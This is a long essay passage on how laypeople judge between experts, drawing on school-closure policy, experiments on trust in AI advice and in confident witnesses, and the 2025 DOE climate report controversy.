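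Ballantyne thinks we must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, so Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* is a little unfair in reading him as telling people to keep to their own. But it asks a good question about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. A field's members might claim a question as theirs without being any better at answering it than outsiders, in which case a novice who always preferred the insiders would gain nothing.

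### An epidemiologist on school closures

Suppose that during an epidemic, an epidemiologist says on television that the government should close schools for six weeks. Levy gives a similar example, observing that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. The recommendation to close schools depends on at least four questions:

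| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|
| How many infections would closing schools prevent? | Epidemiologists, with help from people who study how families behave when schools close |
| How far would pupils fall behind? | Education researchers |
| How many parents would have to stop working? | Labour economists |
| Are the benefits worth the costs? | No single field |

Suppose the epidemiologist has a 90% chance of being roughly right about infections, but only a 60% chance of being right about schooling and a 60% chance of being right about parents' work. If these chances are independent, the probability of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32%. If the epidemiologist took the other two answers from specialists who were each 90% reliable, the probability would rise to about 73%, even though the epidemiologist would know no more about epidemics than before.

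Ballantyne recommends this kind of collaboration and compares it to an "easement", a legal right to cross someone else's land. He admits in a footnote that experts may not know whether their collaborators represent the other field fairly. The epidemiologist is a novice in education, so she faces the novice–expert problem too when she chooses an education researcher.

Even if all three factual answers are right, people may disagree about how much lost schooling is acceptable to prevent a given number of deaths. The epidemiologist's training gives no special authority on that question.

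An epidemiologist can avoid trespassing by making a conditional claim, such as "if families keep their children apart, closing schools will prevent a fifth of infections". Ballantyne treats such claims as part of the expert's own field. A novice can listen for the "if" and ask who is qualified to judge whether the condition holds. This works well when the expert states the assumption, but unstated assumptions are much harder to notice.

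### AI systems have no home field

A chatbot will answer all four questions about school closures in equally fluent prose. A user who asks an epidemiologist about employment at least knows that the epidemiologist trained in something else, but a general-purpose model has no specialty to show the user where its competence ends. In Ballantyne's terms, a model trained on the literature of nearly every field may seldom lack published evidence but can still lack the skill to interpret it.

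An AI model's skills can also vary a great deal within one field. OpenAI used "The jagged frontier" as the subtitle of *Research acceleration* (2026), its report on how coding agents affect its own research. The term comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), it describes how GPT-4 did well at some tasks but badly at others that seemed similar. Using the model for a task it did badly could make the consultants' work worse.

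OpenAI's agents are much better at some tasks than others. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 they succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. A manager who had seen only the monitoring results might give the agents 20 of the coding tasks and expect about 16 successes, rather than the 5 implied by the estimated rate for those tasks.

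A human engineer may also find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code, so these figures do not show that AI agents are more uneven than people. OpenAI's researchers chose the agents' tasks, so the coding tasks may have been unusually hard. Even so, the manager would be wrong, because a high success rate for "AI research" as a whole would be little help to someone who needed one particular kind of task done.

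### Do users expect too much after a success?

People are fairly good at predicting another person's performance on one task from their performance on another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports that Vafa and colleagues found this in 2024, but that people made poor predictions about language models. This would make sense if people assume that models find the same things difficult as humans do. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always count the letters in a word, but the same inference has often failed for AI models.

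In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) hypothesized that people read too much into an AI system's successes on tasks that humans find hard and its failures on tasks that humans find easy. In laboratory experiments, they found that people do expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, which distorts their beliefs about it. A user could therefore trust a model too much after it solves an impressive problem, or reject a useful one after a silly mistake.

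A newer experiment found less evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make mistakes on either easier or harder diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the tool less when it made more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. People who follow the subject may have learned to expect strange mistakes.

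These diagrams were all one kind of task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested whether trust carries over between different kinds in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). They gave 240 people three tasks in random order: finding grammatical errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. People estimated its accuracy before each task and after every answer, and chose each time whether to let it answer for them.

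People who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one job rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. So someone who finished the picture questions thinking it was 80% accurate would, on average, start the next job with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who finished thinking it was 40% accurate. People who expected higher accuracy were also more likely to let the assistant answer.

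Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. This seems too strict, since the participants had not been told how the assistant's abilities were related, and a system that does one job well may be somewhat more likely to do another well. Part of the effect may also arise because some people are more optimistic about AI in general, although the researchers tried to allow for this. Stronger evidence of a mistake is that people changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have after seeing a right or wrong answer. They saw the correct answer every time, whereas a novice who asks a chatbot about medicine or law may never see it, and so may never correct a mistaken first impression.

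*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Users might do better to keep a separate record of how well a system does on each kind of task, starting with tasks whose answers they can check.

An AI system could help by following Gerken's rule and warning users when a question is beyond its competence, but it would have to recognize when that is the case. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but greater ability does not guarantee better self-knowledge. Among the GPT and Llama models,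 the more capable ones were not consistently better at predicting their own success. Users should take it seriously when an overconfident model warns that it may be wrong, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

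## How do people in fact choose whom to believe?

A chatbot's warning helps only if users heed it, and people don't always treat advice as they should. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, found no systematic account of how laypeople choose between experts. But psychologists have extensively studied how people assess what others tell them. Their research suggests that people use something like most of Goldman's sources of evidence, and use them much better when they don't already care about the answer.

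### Competent, honest and well-meaning

In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to read a blog post by an invented scientist about a drug meant to sharpen thinking. Readers rated him on pairs of opposites such as "competent–incompetent" and "honest–dishonest". Their ratings formed three clusters, which the researchers called expertise, integrity and benevolence. Ratings from 345 people in a second study fitted the same pattern.

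In a third study, 137 people rated six possible authors of a post about neurology. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied medicine for three semesters | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Neurologist who withheld findings that contradicted earlier results | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
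| Neurologist who publishes all data for others to check | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Neurologist accused of releasing a drug for profit without proper safety research | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Neurologist who wants research to benefit patients and society | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Readers responded to both credentials and interests. They also rated the neurologist who hid findings more than a point lower in competence than the one who published everything. This is partly reasonable, because a scientist who ignores contrary results is probably a worse guide to the truth, whatever their training. But Hendriks and colleagues told readers about the misconduct and asked only for ratings. Outside an experiment, a layperson would have to find out about the misconduct and then decide whom to believe.

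People around the world also seem surer of scientists' competence than of their motives. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest and 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing. These results count against the idea that the public has stopped trusting science. But they are little help in explaining how people choose between two scientists, since general trust in scientists applies to both.

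### Confidence before and after a mistake

Most people give confidence more weight than Goldman did. He left it off his list and thought a smooth, quick manner was only a weak sign of knowledge. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that people assume a confident person is likely to be right until they learn how well that person's confidence matches the facts, which psychologists call calibration.

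In one experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), people compared two witnesses to a car accident. As The Psychologist describes it, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. This is sensible, because only the confident witness had been certain of something false, which is a reason to doubt their other certainties.

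However, people may forgive overconfidence that a person never puts into words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose a partner for a test of reading emotions in faces, with a chance of winning $50. Some read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other expected to be below average. The rest watched videos in which the candidates only talked about themselves. One sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

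At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. Then everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among the readers but stayed at 67% among the viewers. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave similar results.

Tenney and colleagues suggest this is because people can deny that their posture or tone of voice made any particular claim. The man in the video had said nothing about his score, so nobody could catch him in a false claim. In a later experiment, people did punish a confident manner when it was clearly about a claim that turned out to be false. But the viewers of the video still preferred the confident man after learning that he had done as badly as his rival, which is harder to justify. An economist who says on television that growth will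 reach 3% may therefore risk more than one who merely sounds authoritative.

### Children who keep score

Children start using track records before they go to school. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed 41 children films of two women naming four familiar objects. One woman might call a brush a brush while the other called it a plate. The women then gave conflicting made-up names to things the children didn't recognise, such as part of a toilet.

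When one woman had always been right, both three- and four-year-olds tended to believe her. When one had been right three times out of four and the other never, four-year-olds still favoured the more accurate woman, but three-year-olds chose more or less at random. The younger children seemed to distrust anyone who had made even one mistake, while the older ones seemed to compare how many mistakes each woman had made.

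These children had an advantage over Goldman's novices because they already knew what a brush was. They could check the women's answers to easy questions and use the results to decide whom to believe on hard ones. A juror may not know enough about crash reconstruction to check any of the experts' answers.

Children also learn to put accuracy before confidence. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds. When the children knew nothing about two speakers' records, they sided with the confident one 59% of the time. When they had seen the confident speaker make four mistakes and the hesitant one make none, this fell to 41%. The younger half of these children sided with the confident speaker 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and the older half did so 32% of the time.

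Judging calibration is harder. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six heard from two witnesses, each of whom made one true statement and one false one. One witness was confident about both statements, while the other was unsure about the false one. Adults later believed the witness who had been unsure, but children believed the one who was always confident. Adults who had to do another task at the same time also believed the confident witness, so people who consult experts while tired, ill or in a hurry may do the same.

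Whether someone is nice can also affect whether children believe them. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust*, combined 88 experiments and found that three-year-olds did not favour a knowledgeable person with bad social qualities over a less knowledgeable person with good ones, but children aged four to six did. These experiments may not all measure the same skill. *Savvy or haphazard?* reports that among 176 children, those who did well on one kind of test were mostly no more likely to do well on another.

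### When the expert is on the wrong side

Adults sometimes do worse than four-year-olds when the question touches their values. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, a Cultural Cognition Project study by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, sorted American adults by outlook, from egalitarian and communitarian to hierarchical and individualistic. According to Pacific Standard, participants then looked over a fictional expert's credentials and read a little of his writing. He always had a doctorate from one major university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, and only his stated position varied.

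Individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to regard him as an expert when he called climate change an established risk, but over 50 points more likely when he called the evidence unsettled. Questions about nuclear waste and concealed handguns produced similar divisions.

It can be rational to think less of an expert for disagreeing with you. Suppose you are 90% sure of a claim and think that a stranger is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 80% of the time, or a fraud, who is right 50% of the time. You should be 60% confident that the stranger is an expert if they agree with you, and 34% confident if they disagree. But the fictional scientist had excellent credentials. If these had made you 95% confident that he was an expert before you learned his position, your confidence should rise to 97% if he agrees and fall to 91% if he disagrees.

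This comparison is rough, because a yes-or-no question can turn small differences in confidence into large differences in answers. But Kahan and his colleagues' participants probably gave the expert's credentials too little weight. Many of them were also not novices in Goldman's sense, since they trusted their own opinions enough to judge the expert by them. If they had taken those opinions from people who shared their values, judging experts this way would strengthen any mistakes the group had made, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chamber.

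Values also affect how people judge agreement among experts, the second of Goldman's sources. When Kahan and his colleagues asked participants what most experts thought, the answers depended on the participants' outlook. Someone who tries to side with the majority of experts can therefore side with the minority by mistake.

Politics can distort people's judgment even on questions unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Joseph Marks and colleagues let people learn how others answered political questions and how well they sorted geometric shapes. People then chose whose advice to hear on the shapes, with money at stake. They preferred those who shared their politics, even over others who had been more accurate, and wrongly believed that like-minded people were better at the task. Few people have strong prior opinions about how to sort unfamiliar shapes, so such opinions can't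 justify this preference. The participants misjudged each other's accuracy even though they had better evidence of each person's track record than most voters get about an economist.

There is some evidence against the view that people accept only experts who share their outlook. If they do, telling the public that scientists agree might divide it further. Sander van der Linden and colleagues argue in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that this prediction has largely failed. They were defending their own research on such messages, so they were not neutral, but their point is fair, because people can be prejudiced against a single expert without rejecting all expert opinion.

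### Vigilant or gullible?

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and others argued in 2010 that people have evolved "epistemic vigilance", mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. If listeners were easily fooled, they would have done better to stop listening, and communication would not have lasted. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo explain, Mercier's later work describes people who check whether a message is plausible and well argued, and whether its source had access to the facts, has been right before, has the majority's support and has reason to be careful.

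Several of these mechanisms resemble Goldman's sources. Putting the experiments together gives a mixed picture of how well people use each source:

| Goldman's source | What people do with it |
|---|---|
| Arguments | They respond to good objections, but also to length, jargon and confidence |
| Agreement | They give weight to the majority, but misjudge what most experts think when values are involved |
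| Credentials and appraisals | They notice them, but discount them when the expert's position is unwelcome |
| Interests and biases | They rate self-interested experts as less trustworthy, but may follow their advice anyway |
| Track records | They use them from an early age if mistakes are obvious, but misread them when politics intrudes |

The experiments that support the optimists mostly made the relevant cue easy to see. A child watched someone call a brush a plate, and a mock juror learned for certain that a witness had been wrong. In a real dispute between experts, people may never find out who made the mistakes. The pessimists' experiments are more troubling because Kahan and Marks also gave people clear evidence, and many still misjudged it.

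Some of this failure comes from vigilance itself. Checking whether a message fits what you already believe protects you from a stranger's absurd claims, but it also leads you to reject a scientist who is right when you are wrong. Mercier claims that good arguments can overcome this resistance. That may be true in conversation among friends, but arguments help less when they are esoteric.

Mercier also thinks that people whose vigilance fails become stubborn rather than gullible. The distracted adults who believed the overconfident witness seem to be a counterexample, although they had to choose one of the two witnesses and could not reject both.

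Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman and his followers tend to treat novices as all alike. They distinguish people who have trouble assessing the content of a message, people who have trouble assessing its source, and people who have trouble with both. Someone with little schooling may struggle to follow a complicated argument but know which doctor to trust, while a well-educated partisan may follow the argument easily but dismiss it because of who is making it. Organised deception can also mislead a capable novice. The tobacco industry spent heavily to make scientists appear still divided about smoking and lung cancer, so people who tried to follow the majority view couldn't easily tell what it was.

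These differences create a problem for honest experts too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials could tell everyone to wear a mask at all times, or explain when masks helped and which kinds fitted best. The simple message might annoy people who could see that a mask was pointless on a solitary walk, while the detailed one might confuse others. Officials who issued both risked looking inconsistent.

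The classification is useful, but it describes people's failures without explaining them, because it defines competent novices as those whose judgments tend to be accurate. It also applies to only one subject at a time, since a person who is bad at choosing between climate scientists may be very good at choosing a plumber.

### Can people tell good AI advice from bad?

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people prefer advice from machines or from other people, possibly because people trust machines until they see one fail. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

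Medicine is a good test because doctors can judge the answers that laypeople see. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on a health website. The rest came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into more and less accurate groups. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. They were also quite willing to follow inaccurate advice that could have harmed them.

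The model was old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But a more accurate model does not ensure that its users reach the right answer. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group that used other sources of their choice.

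In that trial, an excellent adviser was not enough. Users still had to decide which symptoms to mention and which of several suggestions to take seriously, which is hard without medical knowledge. A good doctor asks about symptoms the patient has left out. Newer chatbots may do this better than the models in the trial, which included GPT-4o.

### When checking adds confidence but not accuracy

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used older OpenAI models to test whether users can do better by questioning the system or looking things up. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

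In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the AI's initial answers. They moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people were right and the AI's initial answer was wrong, they had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Socrates used the same method, which would fail against a system that was consistently wrong.

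Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the AI got wrong. Hearing the other side seems to help most when the adviser is mistaken, which fits some of the results on AI debate.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, saw the AI's answer to each and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. After up to 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every AI answer without checking it.

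Researching the AI's answers made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. If an AI's answer contains five true statements and one false one, a person who confirms several of the true ones may feel reassured about the conclusion. Later participants showed the same bias even though they earned $15 for each correct answer.

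Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made good researchers less accurate, but its answers may have brought strong and weak researchers closer to its own accuracy.

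Recchia and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation of why Bowman and colleagues' participants did better with a model than either the participants or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may just have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works well while people know things the model doesn't, but they can't use it to supervise a model that knows everything they know and more. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found a similar limit. People working with an AI tended to do better than either did alone when the people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

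The same bias could affect people who assess whether an AI system is safe. They may know or guess what the system has said about itself, and if it is usually right about other things, they may start by believing it. Recchia and colleagues warn that this could happen even if the assessment method never shows them the system's answer.

One remedy would be for people to do their own research before they see the AI's answer. If the unaided researchers' mistakes were independent of the AI's, the researchers and the AI would agree on about 62% of the questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. People could then ask a specialist about the questions on which they and the AI disagreed.

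## How do the cues fare in the climate dispute?

Laypeople can consult thousands of specialists on climate change, yet many still disagree about what the specialists think. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can work out whom to believe about global warming, mostly from Wikipedia and the pages it links to. If she is right, citizens can vote responsibly on policies that depend on science they cannot assess themselves.

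### Anderson's tests

Anderson ranks people by their expertise on a scientific question, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field.
3. Scientists with doctorates in other fields.
4. Outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks the field's statistics.
5. Scientists with doctorates in the field.
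6. Scientists who regularly publish in its peer-reviewed journals.
7. Scientists whose current work other experts in the field widely use.
8. Leaders of the field, who may have won its major prizes or developed its standard methods.

She thinks the weight of testimony should rise most steeply over the last three levels.

Her second test is honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, using data misleadingly and persistently misrepresenting opponents count against an expert. The third is whether experts answer their critics. Bad signs include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it.

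Anderson illustrates the third test with a person who claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist responds by describing a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales. If the person just repeats the claim, even a layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that the objection hasn't been answered. If the person instead replies that two of the fossils are reptiles, the reply is false but has the form of an answer, so Anderson grants that the person passes. A layperson can therefore use the test to spot people who ignore objections, but not people who answer them badly.

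Finally, the layperson checks for a consensus, using surveys of the research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful of experts dissent.

These tests were easy to apply in 2011 because much of the opposition was easy to discount. The Oregon Petition against the theory of global warming had a claimed 31,072 signers, but only 3,697 said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

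### Five scientists and a government report

A harder case came in July 2025, when the Trump administration wanted to repeal the "endangerment finding" of 2009. In that finding, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles rested on it. On July 29 the Department of Energy published a report by five authors whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. The EPA's repeal proposal cited the report at least 16 times, according to *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026).

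The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. According to the Department of Energy's (2025) summary, they found that this warming seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that American policy will have undetectably small direct effects on the climate. They also argued that natural variability and flawed models make it hard to attribute warming or extreme weather to human emissions. Judith Curry, one of the five, wrote on her blog that official assessments had neglected several of the report's topics, including the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants and the case against using extreme emissions scenarios.

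More than 85 scientists replied in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025). They call the key claims misleading or fundamentally incorrect, and accuse the five of selecting convenient evidence, exaggerating uncertainty and misquoting research. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, issued their own 135-page review and concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had grown stronger.

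### The authors' credentials

| Author | Background | Approximate level in Anderson's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| John Christy | Atmospheric scientist; a lead author of the UN climate panel's 2001 assessment | 7 or 8 |
| Judith Curry | Climate scientist with 192 peer-reviewed papers; chaired her department for 13 years | 7 |
| Steven Koonin | Theoretical physicist; member of the National Academy of Sciences | 3 or 4 |
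| Ross McKitrick | Economist who has published on climate statistics | 4 |
| Roy Spencer | Meteorologist; built the first satellite temperature record with Christy | 7 or 8 |

At least three of the five rank very high on credentials. Andrew Dessler, one of their fiercest critics, called them the few more or less credible scientists who make this case. Credentials therefore do little to help a layperson choose between the two sides. Koonin's place in the Academy could even mislead a layperson, because he earned it as a physicist. A doctorate in atmospheric science also gives no authority on agriculture, deaths from heat and cold, or economic growth, all of which the report covered.

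It is also unsurprising that Wright could find five distinguished dissenters. Suppose a field has 5,000 experts and 3% of them reject the mainstream view. That makes 150 dissenters, enough for 30 such panels. The panel's existence is nearly as likely if the mainstream is right as if it is wrong, so it is very weak evidence against the mainstream. The 85 scientists on the other side are likewise very weak evidence for the mainstream, because Dessler and Kopp could have found that many even if only half of the 5,000 experts accepted the mainstream view.

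### Money and politics

Each side can accuse the other of bias. Wright used to run an oilfield services company, and Koonin was once chief scientist at BP. Many of their critics depend on government research money, which the administration was cutting by billions of dollars. Curry accuses mainstream climate scientists of "alarmism and advocacy" and of enforcing a false consensus.

Goldman's rule requires much better evidence of bias on one side than on the other, and a lawsuit against the Energy Department produced some such evidence. Two environmental groups sued the department in August 2025 under a law governing outside advisers to the government. On January 30, 2026, a federal court ruled that the department had violated the law's requirements for open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP).

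The department also had to release the group's emails. In one, from April 2025, Spencer hoped the report would provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original reasoning into question. He later told Waldman, "We were kept in the dark about how our report would be used," which is hard to reconcile with that email. Travis Fisher, the adviser who organised the work, had also told the group that the EPA would wait for their report and include it in its rulemaking. The EPA later said it "did not engage at all" with the group.

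Koonin wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the report was "entirely our work, free from political influence". Spencer said that nobody had restricted what the authors could address or pressured them over their conclusions. The emails Waldman quotes don't show officials dictating a scientific result, and Spencer may sincerely have thought the 2009 finding was weak. He also fairly points out that governments use the UN panel's reports for policy too.

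The ruling was about procedure, and a group that met in public could have written the same report. But the finding about balance matters to a layperson, because a group chosen from one side is less likely to catch its own mistakes.

RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), a post on a blog by mainstream climate scientists, emphasizes an email in which Koonin urged the authors to keep their messages among themselves, in case people "of nefarious intent" twisted them. The email looks bad, as private emails often do. In 2009 someone stole emails from mainstream scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics said the emails proved deception. Several inquiries found no scientific misconduct.

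### Checking the citations

Misrepresentation separates the sides better. Several scientists whose work the five authors cited complained about how they had used it:

- Robert Kopp, who studies sea levels, said that the authors had misrepresented his research by picking out a single tide gauge.
- Dessler said that they had stressed his finding that warming could reduce deaths from cold and played down the forecast rise in deaths from heat.
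- Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, said that they had correctly reported that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide but ignored her results on nutrition. When the carbon dioxide doubled, wheat and rice had about 10% less protein and 30% less of the B vitamins.

A layperson can compare a paper's summary with the report's account of it, and needs little expertise to notice if the report left out half. Checking the report's sentences one by one would not be enough. Dessler told Waldman and Storrow (2025, *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate*) that the report was generally correct but "carefully filtered". Not every scientist complained. Matt Burgess, an economist whose research on extreme scenarios appears in the report, said that it cited him accurately.

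Eight reviewers from inside the Energy Department also criticised the draft. One said it was misleading to describe how climate change could help plants without mentioning the drawbacks. Another called the criticism of climate models "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". These comments deserve more weight than similar ones from Dessler, because the reviewers worked for the department whose head had commissioned the report. They were also anonymous, which may have made it easier for them to be blunt.

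Laypeople can judge at least one of the arguments without knowing any climatology. Burgess agrees with the five authors that the economic costs of climate change are more uncertain than people often admit. But he points out that "uncertainty cuts both ways", so the costs could also be higher than expected.

### Did the authors answer their critics?

The five authors said they welcomed criticism. McKitrick told Waldman that they had gone through the internal reviews carefully and "had enough time to deal with all the review comments". Curry described the resulting changes as fairly minor. RealClimate called the authors' responses almost entirely non-substantive, but a layperson who can't judge the science can't easily tell whether the comments called for more than minor changes.

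Koonin called the report peer-reviewed, although the reviewers were department employees and Curry was still expecting "a more formal external peer review". Curry also promised to spend considerable time responding to the public, and complained that the UN panel had ignored comments from people like her. The department has since disbanded the group, so it would be unfair to blame the authors for not revising the official report.

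Anderson thought this test clearly favoured the mainstream in 2011. In her main example, McKitrick co-wrote a 2003 critique of a well-known reconstruction of temperatures over the past 1,000 years. One of the original scientists published a corrected version in 2004, which showed the same recent warming. In 2006 the National Academy of Sciences reported errors in the original work but confirmed its main result, and other scientists reached similar conclusions by different methods. Some critics ignored these responses and continued to allege fraud.

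Some of the five authors do not fit her further claim that opponents of the mainstream neither publish in peer-reviewed journals nor revise their conclusions. In the 1990s, Christy and Spencer's satellite record showed almost no warming. Other scientists found errors in how the pair had allowed for changes in the satellites' orbits. Christy and Spencer corrected the record, which now shows warming.

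That episode also bears on track records. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reported in 2020 that 14 of 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, matched later observations once they allowed for the actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. This is a good record, and a layperson can check the basic prediction of warming against thermometer readings. Christy replies that models overestimate warming in parts of the atmosphere. He is right about some models, but a layperson cannot easily tell how much that matters. A good record on temperature also does not show that anyone can predict economic damage.

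### How many climate scientists agree?

The best-known measurements of the consensus come from Naomi Oreskes (2004), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009), William Anderegg and colleagues (2010), John Cook and colleagues (2013) and Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021).

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | Read the abstracts of research papers | 75% accepted human-caused warming, at least implicitly; 25% took no position; none rejected it |
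| Doran and Zimmerman | Surveyed earth scientists | 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change called human activity a significant cause |
| Anderegg and colleagues | Sorted researchers by the public statements they had signed and the assessments they had worked on, then counted their papers | 97–98% of the most active researchers accepted human-caused warming |
| Cook and colleagues | Had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 | 97% of abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming |
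| Lynas and colleagues | Sampled 3,000 papers published since 2012 | Four were sceptical, so agreement was above 99% |

Each method has weaknesses. Doran and Zimmerman's 97% was 75 out of only 77 people. Anderegg and colleagues could classify only researchers who had taken a public position or helped write an assessment. Their paper counts would also understate the dissenters' expertise if journals were biased against dissenting papers.

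Critics of Cook and colleagues objected that about two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, that the volunteers came from a website that defends mainstream climate science, and that few abstracts quantified the human share of the warming. The first objection is weak because papers seldom restate settled matters. Astronomers, for example, rarely write that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cook and colleagues could answer the second with the scientists' ratings of their own papers, which also gave 97%. The economist Richard Tol attacked the study's methods but agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused climate change. Lynas and colleagues counted papers with no position as part of the consensus, but the figure is still about 99.5% without them.

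The third objection matters more. These studies show that scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but they provide much less information about how fast it will warm and almost none about what the warming will cost. They are strong evidence against any suggestion that the Sun or natural variability explains most of the recent warming, but they don't refute the five authors' claims about economic damage. Dessler and Kopp themselves write that no one knows what the socioeconomic effects will be.

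Climate scientists also share data, models and teachers, so the views of thousands of them amount to far fewer independent opinions. Agreement among institutions with different interests helps address this concern. Anderson counted 32 national science academies that endorsed the theory of global warming. The American, Chinese and Russian academies all signed a joint statement in 2005, and it is hard to think of a political motive they would share.

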